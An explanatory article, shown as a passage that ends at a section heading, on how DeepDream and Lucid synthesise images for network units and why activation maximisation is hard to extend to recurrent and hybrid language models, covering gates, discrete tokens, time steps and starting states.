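# Why DeepDream and Lucid have been hard to extend to recurrent networks

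## What changes when a network reads a sequence and keeps a state

Feature visualisation is a way of finding out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. A researcher picks the part, and a program synthesises an input that activates it strongly. Two well-known programs, DeepDream and Lucid, do this for image networks, so the result is a picture, often with dog snouts, wheels or half-formed buildings in it. Google's DeepDream takes an existing image and repeatedly adds the features that a chosen layer detects. Lucid, an open-source library, can build an image from random noise for a single unit, or neuron, which is one of the numbers a network computes on the way to its output.

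Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time, such as a word or a video frame, and carry forward a summary of what came before. Since at least the mid-2010s, researchers have wanted the kind of evidence about units in these networks that DeepDream and Lucid provide for image networks. The methods behind both have been hard to extend to recurrent networks, especially when the sequence is text.

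### What the image case takes for granted

A convolutional neural network passes an image, as a grid of pixel values, through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer below and records where each filter's pattern occurs. Molnar's textbook chapter *Learned Features* explains that early layers usually respond to edges and simple textures, later layers respond to more complex patterns and then to objects or parts of objects, and the last layers use these features to classify the image. Activation maximisation visualises a feature by holding the weights fixed and changing the pixels until a chosen unit's activation is high.

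DeepDream and Lucid rely on two features of image networks. First, a program can make a pixel slightly brighter and still have an image, so it can improve the image in small steps. Second, the network receives the whole image at once, so the activation depends only on that image and not on anything the network processed earlier.

### Recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs

A recurrent network computes a new hidden state at every step from the previous hidden state and the current input:

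$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t)$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $h_t$ is the list of numbers that the network carries forward. *RNNs and LSTMs* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) introduces the subject with the simplest version, in which $F$ multiplies the old state by one matrix and the input by another, adds the results and applies a non-linear function to the sum: $h_t = g(Uh_{t-1} + Wx_t)$. The matrices $U$ and $W$ are the same at every step. Jurafsky and Martin set the initial state $h_0$ to a vector of zeros.

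The loop alone does not block methods that need gradients (the rates at which an activation changes as the input changes). Jurafsky and Martin explain that for a given sequence one can unroll the network, copying its layers for each time step and using the same weights in every copy. This produces an ordinary feedforward network, roughly as deep as the sequence is long, and the standard algorithm can compute gradients through it. They describe this for training, but a researcher can use the same calculation to find how to change the input at step 3 to raise a unit's activation at step 20.

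Simple recurrent networks cope badly with long sequences, because gradients tend to shrink as they pass back through many steps. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, reduces the problem by carrying a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, and controlling it with gates. A gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and the previous $h$ and then multiplies into something else. Course notes from Harvey Mudd College give the division of labour. The forget gate $f$ controls how much of the old cell carries over, the input gate $i$ controls how much new material enters, and the output gate $o$ controls how much of the cell shows up in $h_t$:

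$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $g_t$ is the candidate new content. Olah's *Understanding LSTM Networks* gives an example from language. The cell state might hold the gender of the current subject so that the network can choose the right pronoun, and the forget gate should clear it when a new subject appears. If "hidden state" means everything an LSTM carries from one step to the next, it consists of both vectors.

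The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, has only one state vector. FAU's *Lecture Notes in Deep Learning* describe a single update gate that selects, for each number in the vector, between the old value and a proposed replacement. A reset gate controls how much of the old state goes into the proposal. There is no output gate, so the unit outputs its whole memory at every step.

### Tokens, one-hot vectors and embeddings

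In a language model, the input $x_t$ starts as a token, which is a word or word piece from a fixed vocabulary. The model represents the token as a one-hot vector with one entry per vocabulary item, where the token's own entry is 1 and the rest are 0. Multiplying this vector by a learned matrix $E$ selects one column of $E$, called the token's embedding. The rest of the model operates on the embedding, a vector of continuous numbers.

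According to its model card, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a vocabulary of 248,320 entries (some of them padding) and works with vectors of 4,096 numbers. Its embeddings are therefore at most 248,320 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and almost every location in that space corresponds to no token. Computers also store pixel values in whole steps, but those values lie on a scale, so a value between two greys is another grey. The point halfway between the embeddings of "dog" and "seventeen" usually corresponds to no token.

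### Recurrence in current language models

LSTMs are still relevant, even though the transformer replaced them as the standard language model, because some newer models use recurrent layers again. A transformer has no loop over time. Its attention layers let each position use the earlier tokens directly, and when it generates text it keeps a cache with entries for each of them. The cache grows with the text, and the work of comparing all positions grows with the square of its length. Raschka's *Hybrid attention* describes how developers have responded by replacing most attention layers with recurrent ones, which carry a state of fixed size. In one such hybrid, Qwen3.5, 45 of the 60 layers are of a recurrent type called Gated DeltaNet, and 15 are attention layers. Nemotron 3 Nano has 23 layers of another recurrent type, Mamba-2, and only six attention layers.

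The state in these layers is often a matrix. Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026), in *On Subquadratic Architectures*, put several designs into one notation, in which Mamba-2 reads

$C_t = f_t C_{t-1} + i_t\, k_t \otimes v_t, \qquad h_t = q_t C_t$

The layer computes a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$ from the current input. It scales down the old matrix $C_{t-1}$, adds the outer product of $k_t$ and $v_t$, and reads out the result with a query vector $q_t$. The carried state is now the matrix $C_t$, and $h_t$ is only what the layer reads from it. The numbers $f_t$ and $i_t$ are forget and input gates much like an LSTM's, but they depend only on the layer's current input, whereas an LSTM's also depend on its previous output. Hartl and colleagues liken Mamba-2 to a GRU because one quantity sets both of its gates. Gated DeltaNet adds a step that erases old content before writing. RWKV-7,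 an openly released recurrent language model from 2025, also keeps matrices as its state.

These states are large. Qwen's card lists 64 value heads per Gated DeltaNet layer, with a head dimension of 128. Each layer's state is therefore 64 matrices of 128 by 128, or about a million numbers, and the 45 layers together hold about 47 million. All of these numbers keep changing as the model reads.

### Three differences and four cases

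Moving from an image network to a recurrent language model changes three things, and discussions of the difficulty tend not to distinguish them.

When the sequence is text, the input is discrete. A program can no longer improve it in small steps, because the smallest possible change replaces one token with another.

The input also becomes ordered in time. The network recomputes each unit at every step, so a unit has one activation for each item in the sequence. An item can affect later activations but not earlier ones.

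In a recurrent network, a unit's activation depends on the current token and the network's state. The state has a fixed size, so it cannot keep a separate entry for every earlier token. A transformer's units also depend on earlier text, but through a cache that has an entry for each token.

Four kinds of network help to pull these apart.

| Network | Discrete input | Order in time | Carried state of fixed size |
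|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network on images | no | no | no |
| LSTM on continuous motion data | no | yes | yes |
| Transformer on text | yes | yes | no |
| Recurrent language model | yes | yes | yes |

The comparison is loose because the networks people have studied also differ in size, task and date. Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 fall between the last two rows because an early word can influence a later unit through the recurrent state, the attention cache, or both.

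An LSTM trained on motion data helps test whether recurrence is the whole problem. In *Looking Under the Hood*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University, Patil (2019) trained a one-layer LSTM with 150 hidden units to recognise 49 human actions. Each frame is a skeleton of 25 joints with three coordinates per joint, which gives 75 continuous numbers per time step. Patil took a real recording of a throw and moved the coordinates along the gradient to strengthen the network's response. The response rose, but after a single step the figure no longer looked human, with the middle of its spine at the top. Patil then required bones to keep their length and several joints to stay within anatomical limits. One step under those constraints gave a useful result, in which the thrower begins in a deeper crouch with the left arm slightly more curled. By iteration 12, where the response peaked, the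 figure was floating in mid-air with its joints nearly on top of one another.

Patil compares this with the noise-like images that fool convolutional classifiers, and the comparison seems right. The optimisation worked through the LSTM without difficulty, but it lacked a good enough description of what moving bodies look like, and image networks have the same problem. However, the gradient formula in the thesis includes only a frame's effect on the LSTM's output at that same frame, and omits its effect on later steps through the state. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one can optimise an input through an LSTM's gates, but rather weak evidence about influence over long periods.

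Video gives a similar result. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) tested LRCN, an activity recogniser in which a convolutional network extracts features from each frame and an LSTM combines them. The researchers synthesised a 160-frame video for each of LRCN's 101 activity classes. The videos looked sensible, though not as good as the team's best still images, but the transitions between frames were not smooth. The researchers traced this to the model, because shuffling the frames of a real video hardly changed its classification. The method therefore worked on a network containing an LSTM and exposed a defect in it, but that network made little use of frame order.

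Neither experiment separates order from carried state. A convolutional network on a time series does, because its input is ordered but it carries no state. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, a survey of methods for sequence models, report that Siddiqui and colleagues synthesised inputs for such networks. Lanchantin and colleagues, they report, did the same for convolutional classifiers of DNA, which is discrete but has only four letters. The studies they describe of character-level recurrent networks instead searched real text for high activations. They also observe that most interpretability research had been on images, so the lack of synthesised inputs for recurrent networks may be partly due to how little anyone had tried.

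### Whether anything prevents the method on text

Opinions on applying feature visualisation to text seem opposed. Molnar writes that technically "there is nothing to stop you" from finding the input that most activates a neuron in a recurrent network for text. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) write that feature visualisation had not succeeded on language models, which they attribute to the discrete input.

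Molnar is right that it makes sense to ask which text activates a unit most, since there are finitely many texts of any fixed length and at least one of them must produce the highest activation. But with a vocabulary the size of Qwen3.5's, there are more than $10^{64}$ texts of twelve tokens, too many to try. Nor can the search simply follow the gradient as it does for images, because in text the gradient leads to points between tokens. Molnar's own example rather supports the pessimists. As he notes, Karpathy and colleagues found interpretable neurons in a character-level recurrent network by studying activations on the training data, without any optimisation.

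Thompson and colleagues ran their experiments on Pythia-12B, and the earlier failure they cite was on BERT. Both are transformers, which carry no state of fixed size, so recurrence cannot have caused a failure on either. The earlier work on BERT used relaxed inputs, which are weighted mixtures of tokens in place of single ones; on smaller models they report moderate success. Thompson and colleagues' pessimistic statement describes the position before their own paper, in which they made the method work on Pythia-12B by swapping whole tokens. A recurrent language model also has to deal with discrete text input, and can in principle use the same remedy. Recurrence adds the difficulties that remain after that remedy is in place.

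## How DeepDream and Lucid produce an image for a unit

DeepDream and Lucid use the same objective and update rule, which predate both programs. Much of the later work has aimed to keep the image from turning into noise.

### The objective and the update rule

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) introduced activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. A simpler way to learn what a unit responds to is to look through a dataset for the inputs that activate it most. But one then has to decide how many inputs to keep and work out what they have in common, and there is no need to restrict the search to a dataset at all. Erhan and colleagues searched over all possible images of a given overall size:

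$x^* = \arg\max_{\lVert x\rVert=\rho} a(x)$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values, and $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit. The network's weights stay fixed. The condition $\lVert x\rVert=\rho$ fixes the length of the vector $x$. Without some limit of this kind, there may be no strongest input. For example, a first-layer unit takes a weighted sum of pixels, so multiplying every pixel by ten multiplies that sum by ten. With the limit, the strongest input for such a unit is an image proportional to the unit's weights.

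For deeper units there is usually no such shortcut, so Erhan and colleagues used gradient ascent. They started from random pixels, computed how the activation changes as each pixel changes, and moved the whole image a small step in the direction that raises the activation:

$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x}$

The researcher picks the step size $\eta$. After each step, Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image so that its norm matched the average norm of the images in the dataset. They stopped when the activation was barely rising.

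On small images, this worked better than the researchers expected. With handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels and photograph patches of 12 by 12, most of the nine random starting points led to roughly the same pattern. With patches of 20 by 20, the optimisation no longer converged on a single pattern, which the researchers attributed to the greater complexity of the larger patches.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) brought the method to convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They replaced the fixed size with a penalty on large pixel values, $\lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$. Later work generalises this to

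$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\,[\,a(x) - \lambda R(x)\,]$

$R(x)$, the regulariser, is a number that is high for the kinds of image the researcher wants to avoid, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The update now follows both terms:

$x \leftarrow x + \eta\left(\frac{\partial a(x)}{\partial x} - \lambda\frac{\partial R(x)}{\partial x}\right)$

For a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and the penalty $\lVert x\rVert^2$, the best image satisfies $w - 2\lambda x = 0$, so $x^* = w/(2\lambda)$, which is the same pattern that the fixed-size version gives.

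As Erhan and colleagues point out, the method applies wherever one can compute the gradient, including in an unrolled recurrent network. But it also requires continuous pixels, an image whose number of pixels stays fixed throughout, and an activation that depends on $x$ alone. Erhan and colleagues also assume that people can display the input and make sense of it.

### Choosing what to maximise

A convolutional layer outputs a three-dimensional block of numbers. Two dimensions give a position in the image and the third gives the filter. All the numbers from one filter make up a channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) set out the main targets in *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill.

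| Target | What the program maximises |
|---|---|
| Neuron | One filter's activation at one position |
| Channel | One filter's activations over all positions |
| Layer (the DeepDream objective) | The squares of all activations in the layer |
| Class logit | The score for one class, before the network turns scores into probabilities |

Olah and colleagues made most of their images with the channel target. It relies on a convolutional filter having the same weights at every position, so a channel that detects floppy ears on the left of the image also detects them on the right. Adding up the channel's activations over the image therefore adds up evidence for one feature.

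The squares in the DeepDream objective explain much of how its images look. The gradient of the sum of squares is $2\sum_i a_i\,\partial a_i/\partial x$, so each activation influences the update in proportion to its current value, and a unit at zero contributes nothing. If part of a cloud slightly activates units that respond to birds, the update makes that part more bird-like, which activates those units more strongly and increases their influence on the next update. The result therefore depends heavily on the starting image, and the user doesn't have to specify a feature.

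For whole classes, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit because the probability gave less distinct images. The probability of class $i$ is $p_i = e^{a_i}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$, where the $a_j$ are the logits, and a program can raise it by lowering the scores of all the other classes. Olah and colleagues also got better images from logits, but suggest that the probability may simply be harder to optimise. The derivative supports them to some extent. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in their survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write it as

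$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial x} = p_i\left(\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial x}\right)$

The factor $p_i$ in front is close to zero whenever the network gives the class almost no probability, so the gradient nearly vanishes. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes that factor, and the survey reports that this works well. Maximising the logit alone may produce an image that doesn't show what is distinctive about the class. An image optimised for "hartebeest", for example, will probably also activate "impala" strongly, since the two antelopes look alike.

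### Why plain gradient ascent produces noise

Without a regulariser, the method usually fails to produce a recognisable picture. Nguyen and colleagues' survey shows an image optimised this way for the class "bell pepper". The network classifies it as a bell pepper, but to a person it looks like coloured static. Researchers call such patterns high-frequency because brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next.

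The network's architecture is part of the cause. Many layers move their filters more than one pixel at a time, or keep only a summary of each small block of pixels. Olah and colleagues show that each such layer adds a checkerboard pattern to the gradient, so some pixels receive much larger changes than their neighbours. They do not think this is the full explanation.

The network is also sensitive to high-frequency patterns. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note that natural images consist mainly of smooth, low-frequency variation, while the gradient often has large high-frequency components. Few training photographs are dominated by fine static, so training does little to control how units respond to such images. Adversarial examples exploit the same weakness. For example, a small change along the gradient to a photograph of a school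 bus can make a network label it "ostrich".

Because pixel values are continuous, a program can adjust an image in small steps, but most of the images it can reach this way look nothing like photographs. The remedies all use some knowledge of what photographs are like.

### Penalising fine detail and moving the image

The most direct remedy penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. A common choice of $R(x)$ is the total variation, which adds up those differences over the image:

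$R(x) = \sum_{i,j}\left(|x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j}|\right)$

A program can also blur the image slightly before each step, which in effect penalises higher frequencies more heavily. Both methods rely on the pixels forming a grid in which neighbours usually have similar values. They suppress real edges along with the noise. Olah and colleagues report a slight improvement from a bilateral filter, which blurs the image but keeps edges sharp.

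Another remedy is to shift, rotate or resize the image at random before computing each gradient. Moving the image by a few pixels leaves its content, such as a dog's snout, unchanged, but removes much of the effect of a fine pattern that depends on exact alignment with the network's filters. Over many steps, the program therefore favours patterns that activate the target under all the transformations.

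Olah and colleagues publish their exact settings. They ran 2,560 steps, and at each step they

- padded the image by 16 pixels,
- shifted it by up to 16 pixels,
- resized it by up to 5 per cent either way,
- rotated it by up to 5 degrees,
- shifted it again by up to 8 pixels,
- and cropped off the padding.

### Changing the coordinates

The same recipe can optimise an image's Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations of light to fine stripes, and the Fourier transform gives coefficients for the strength and position of each wave. Olah and colleagues optimised these coefficients after scaling them so that all frequencies have equal energy in typical images.

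The scaling matters more than the waves. Write the image as $x = F^{-1}(s \odot z)$, where $z$ holds the coefficients that the program changes, $s$ holds one scale factor per frequency, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $F^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels. A plain gradient step in $z$ then changes the image by

$\Delta x = \eta\,F^{-1}\!\left(s^2 \odot F\!\left(\frac{\partial a}{\partial x}\right)\right)$

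up to a constant. Natural images have most of their energy in low frequencies, so $s$ is large there and small for fine detail. If one frequency has ten times the scale factor of another, the same gradient moves it a hundred times as far. If $s$ is 1 everywhere, $F^{-1}$ and $F$ cancel and the program takes exactly the steps it would have taken in pixels. Olah and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which adapts the size of each coordinate's step, so the factor in their case is different, but low frequencies still move further.

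Zhu and Cangelosi say that representing the image in frequencies suppresses the noise by itself. Their published algorithm shows no rescaling, but it applies random shifts, resizing and rotation. By the calculation above, those transformations probably suppress more of the noise than the frequency representation does.

Colour needs similar treatment, because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training set and defined new colour coordinates that vary separately. Unlike a penalty, a change of coordinates leaves the best image the same and alters only the route the search takes towards it. They could not tell whether the change only speeds up the search or also leads to different results. Their runs were still improving slowly when they stopped, so the route does affect the images people see.

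MACO, which Fel and colleagues published in 2023, goes further by fixing the strength of each wave at the value found in typical images, so the program can change only the wave's position. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), for example, uses MACO to visualise groups of units that contribute to a classification.

All these coordinates depend on the correlation between a pixel and its left-hand neighbour being about the same everywhere in a photograph. That uniformity makes waves suitable coordinates.

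### Learned priors and multiple images

The methods so far control local texture. They do less for overall composition, so an image for "bell pepper" may contain several shiny green fragments and no whole pepper. One response is to let a second network learn what photographs look like. In a method that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a generator $G$ turns a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers into an image, and the program optimises the code:

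$h^* = \arg\max_h\,[\,a(G(h)) - \lambda R(h)\,]$

The gradient passes back through the network under study to the image, then through the generator to the code. Each step in the code changes many pixels at once, and the search can reach only images that the generator can produce.

The survey also gives a probabilistic account that covers most of these methods. Each step combines a change that raises the target, a change towards images more probable under some distribution $p(x)$, and a little random noise. In plain gradient ascent, every image is equally probable. Simonyan and colleagues' penalty corresponds to a bell-shaped distribution centred on the average image, while a generator provides a much more detailed distribution.

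A strong prior produces the most realistic pictures, but it makes it hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training a classifier on photographs with the colour channels swapped. The generator-based images for that classifier also had swapped colours, which is decent evidence that the generator did not impose normal colours on everything. Subtler details could still come from the generator.

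A single image can mislead even without artefacts. Olah and colleagues describe a channel whose optimised image shows eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests the top of a dog's head. They then optimised several images at once, adding a term that rewards differences in texture between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the channel seemed to respond mainly to fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Another channel responded to cats, foxes and cars. Olah and colleagues took such cases to suggest that single units may be the wrong things to visualise.

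### DeepDream, Lucid and their successors

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) presented the work behind DeepDream in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, and Google released the code soon afterwards. To visualise a class such as "banana", the researchers started from random noise and required neighbouring pixels to be correlated. For the pictures that became famous, they started from a photograph or painting and used the layer objective. Lower layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, while higher layers produced whole objects, mostly animals, because the network was trained mostly on images of animals. The researchers could continue the process indefinitely by feeding each result back in and zooming slightly.

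*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, released in the same month of 2015 as DeepDream, came with open-source software that used regularised optimisation to visualise features at every layer.

The method can provide evidence that a dataset search lacks. In one example from the post, the images that the team synthesised for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm. Photographs of people lifting dumbbells could not settle whether the network responds to the arm, because an arm is in the picture either way. An arm that appears when the program starts from noise is much better evidence that arms raise the score.

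Lucid came out in March 2018, when *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018) announced it as a library that builds on the DeepDream work. It packaged the targets, coordinates and transformations from the 2017 article with pretrained vision models and notebooks that run in a browser, so a user could reproduce the 2017 images without installing anything.

Lucid no longer has active maintainers. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists its repository as archived, with the last change in February 2023. Lucid was written for the first version of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. It does not support TensorFlow 2, according to the GitHub page for Luna, a package built to fill that gap. Lucent adapts Lucid to PyTorch, a rival framework, but its GitHub page describes it as "pre-alpha".

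The techniques have stayed in use longer than the Lucid library. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the 2017 method to visualise directions in a network's activations that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "cat", and reports that optimising without the random transformations still often produces high-frequency artefacts. *SALVE* (2025) applies activation maximisation to the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent. *SALVE* uses the familiar regularisers of total variation, a penalty on large pixel values, and random transformations.

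*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends the method to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise over many steps. Because a feature can be more active at some steps than at others, the extended method analyses its activity over time, then optimises the image at one selected step. Vision methods rarely require the user to choose a time as well as a target.

### What people learn from the images

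In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether these striking images are also good explanations. Participants saw reference images for a channel in Inception-V1, Google's convolutional classifier, then tried to pick which of two new photographs strongly activated that channel. The references were either synthetic images made by the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet.

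People chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With photographs they chose correctly 92 per cent of the time, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster on average. When they saw only one reference image, they were right 65 per cent of the time with synthetic images and 73 per cent with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Photographs also helped more than synthetic images for channels that the researchers had picked because their synthetic images were easy to interpret.

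The two experiments had only 10 and 23 participants, and the task was deliberately easy, since the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's activation. The comparison also favours photographs in one respect, because the reference photographs and test images come from the same dataset, so participants can match them on incidental features such as background. The test is still relevant, because a large part of the purpose of synthetic images is to help people predict how a network handles ordinary photographs. The result also makes the shortage of synthetic inputs for recurrent networks less of a problem, because researchers can look for real text that activates a unit.

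A later experiment in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reduces the problem of incidental matches by using the same photograph for both test images and covering a different part in each, so participants have to judge which part matters to the unit. Among 174 participants, the kind of visualisation and the network both significantly affected how often they chose correctly, so a result for Inception-V1 may not carry over to another model.

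### Whether the images reflect normal behaviour

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to what the unit does on real photographs by building networks in which this happens. In one, they added a small circuit containing a classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49 per cent accuracy. The circuit passes on the activation of a feather-detecting unit when the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut-detecting unit when the input is synthetic. Activation maximisation therefore produces a doughnut, although the unit responds to feathers in every practical use. Altering the visualisations of the whole last layer in this way reduced the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

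Their other construction needs no classifier. Optimised images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so Geirhos and colleagues added a term to each unit that takes effect only above a threshold photographs never reach. Above that threshold, the added term dominates and determines the optimised image. They made all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 network produce nearly the same image, with no change in accuracy.

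Both demonstrations require someone to tamper with the network, so they matter most to an outside auditor inspecting a model that somebody else built. For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues devised a check. If a synthetic image for "cat" reflects how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Through the first two-thirds of Inception-V1's layers, the synthetic image's activations were only about as similar to those for cat photographs as the activations for photographs of unrelated classes were. Similarity rose only in the last third. The check covered only images for output classes, so it provides less evidence about channels in the middle of the network, which are the more common target.

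Recent models still show a gap between optimised and natural inputs. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) optimised inputs to a model that predicts human brain activity. For a brain area that responds to faces, the optimisation found the right kind of feature, but the optimised input raised the predicted activity about four times as much as a portrait photograph did.

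Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on how well a unit's activation for a new image can be predicted from its strongest input, its weakest input and the activation for each. Guessing halfway between the two known activations is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because two units can share the same strongest and weakest inputs and still respond quite differently to all other images.

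The theorem only rules out a guarantee, so it is compatible with Borowski and colleagues' 82 per cent. Trained networks are not arbitrary functions, and for many of their units the strongest input does resemble other strong inputs. But one cannot tell from the image alone whether this is true of a particular unit. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualisation to form hypotheses, and combining it with real examples and other methods before accepting them.

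### Recent attempts to make the images more faithful

The older methods tend to produce worse images on newer networks. When Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same procedure to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, the images for the transformer were more diffuse and had less clear outlines. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that the Fourier method and MACO both produce repetitive patterns on current architectures.

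The alternative method matches the distribution of activations in real images instead of maximising the target's activation. It takes real images that activate the target strongly and records how activations are distributed within each channel of selected earlier layers. It then sorts the synthetic image's activations in each channel and pulls the largest towards the largest in the real images, the second largest towards the second largest, and so on. An image covered in repeated beaks is penalised because it produces too many high activations. For units inside the network, the method also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the target, so that grass does not appear in the image for a beak detector merely because birds often stand on grass.

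Görgün and colleagues report clearer images by several measures, including a study with human participants. The method takes about 40 seconds per class image, compared with 23 to 28 for MACO. Its main drawback is that it needs real examples of what activates the unit before it starts, so it is less likely to reveal something those examples do not contain.

*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that hand-designed regularisers may introduce biases, and proposes a method based on the distribution of natural images instead. In *Structured Visual Landscape*, Zhao and Wang (2026) combine two generative models to produce a realistic image for a unit or brain region without optimising each image separately. Both approaches depend on a good model of natural images, so it will probably still be hard to separate the generator's contribution from the network's.

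## Choosing the unit, the time step and the starting state

In an image network, choosing a unit nearly settles what activation maximisation should maximise, because the unit has one activation per picture. In a recurrent network, the researcher also has to choose a time step and a starting state, which is the network's state before the first input. These choices can change the result completely.

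### What the program maximises

Suppose a network reads the inputs $x_1$ to $x_T$ from a starting state $h_0$. The activation of unit $j$ at step $t$ is

$a_{j,t}(x_1,\dots,x_t;\,h_0)$

Gradient ascent maximizes a single number, so the researcher has to reduce these $T$ activations to one value. The researcher also has to choose the starting state $h_0$.

An LSTM also requires a choice between maximising the cell state $c_t$ and the output $h_t$. Each entry of $h_t$ lies between −1 and 1. A cell entry has no fixed limit because each step can add almost 1 to it, so maximising it favours sequences that keep adding. A cell entry can also be large while the matching output is near zero, because the output gate is closed. Shickel and Rashidi reproduce a picture of an LSTM reading text, coloured by $\tanh(c)$, which leaves out the output gate. Maximising $h$ for the same unit would also require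 an input that opens the gate at the right moment.

### Choosing the step

There are three obvious ways to get one number from a unit's activations.

| Choice | Quantity | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Last step | $a_{j,T}$ | Inputs that leave the unit high at the end |
| Mean over steps | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t a_{j,t}$ | Inputs that activate the unit early and keep it active |
| Maximum over steps | $\max_t a_{j,t}$ | Inputs that produce one high peak anywhere |

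Taking a unit's mean activation over time steps is similar to using the channel target for images, which adds up a filter's activations over all positions. The difference is that a convolutional filter computes the same function of the pixels at every position. A recurrent unit uses the same weights at every step, but its state changes, so its activations at steps 3 and 20 may be evidence of different things. The mean is also a poor target for units that respond only briefly. If a unit responds to a closing quotation mark, an input that keeps it mildly active throughout can score higher than one that contains the quotation mark.

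The maximum handles brief responses better. However, its gradient comes only from the step that is currently highest, so the program may settle on whichever step happened to be highest for the random starting input. If the objective uses only the last step, inputs near the beginning may hardly change during the optimisation, and a reader could mistake the leftover random values for part of the pattern.

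In practice, the network's design often determines which time steps are maximised. Patil's motion classifier adds up the LSTM's outputs over all frames before its final layer, so maximising a class score means maximising a weighted sum over time. *Deep Motif Dashboard* (Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues, 2016) averages the outputs instead, in networks trained to predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that regulates genes, binds to a given stretch of DNA. For a fixed length, the same input maximises both the sum and the mean. If the program can also change the length, the sum rewards longer sequences.

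Lanchantin and colleagues also plotted the classifier's score after each letter of a sequence. For most of the sequences they tested, the prediction switched from negative to positive near a known binding pattern. A researcher could use such a curve to pick a time step before optimising anything.

The researcher must also choose the length of the input sequence, whereas an image network usually fixes the size of its input. A sequence that is too short may prevent the behaviour from occurring. For example, Karpathy and colleagues found a unit that tracks position within a line of text, which nobody could discover from five-character inputs. With a longer sequence, the program has to set more inputs, many of which may have little effect on the chosen step.

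A transformer also computes each unit at every position, so the need to choose a time step and an input length comes from the order of the input, not from carrying a state between steps. Choosing a starting state is more specific to recurrent networks.

### A unit with two stable states

One unit is enough to show the difficulty. Let

$h_t = \tanh(3h_{t-1} + x_t)$

with every input $x_t$ between −1 and 1. From $h_0 = 0$, an input of +1 gives $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$, and a second +1 gives $\tanh(3 \times 0.76 + 1) \approx 0.997$. Two inputs of −1 give −0.997. Someone who ran activation maximisation from a zero state would conclude, reasonably, that the unit responds to positive inputs.

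If the unit starts at 0.995 instead, a constant input of −1 takes it to 0.963, then 0.955, and it settles at about 0.952. The same input that produced a strongly negative activation from zero now leaves the unit almost fully active. An input of +1 still gives the highest activation, about 0.999. But switching from −1 to +1 now raises the activation by only about 0.05, compared with almost 2 from the zero state, so a high activation mostly reflects where the unit started.

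Under a constant input of −1, the unit stays positive if it starts above about 0.53 and becomes negative if it starts below that. A single input of +1 from the zero state takes the unit to 0.76, and after that no sequence of permitted inputs can make it negative. So the activation at step 20 is about 0.95 if the first input is +1 and the other nineteen are −1, but about −0.999 if all twenty are −1.

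In a simple recurrent network, the last input and the old state contribute separately to a sum, so the last input that raises a unit most is the same whatever the state. Gates remove that guarantee. In an LSTM, the input with the best effect through the forget gate from one state can have the worst effect from another. If the old cell entry is +5, an input can keep the activation high by holding the forget gate near 1. If the entry is −5, the input should push the gate towards 0 to discard the negative value.

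### Starting from zero

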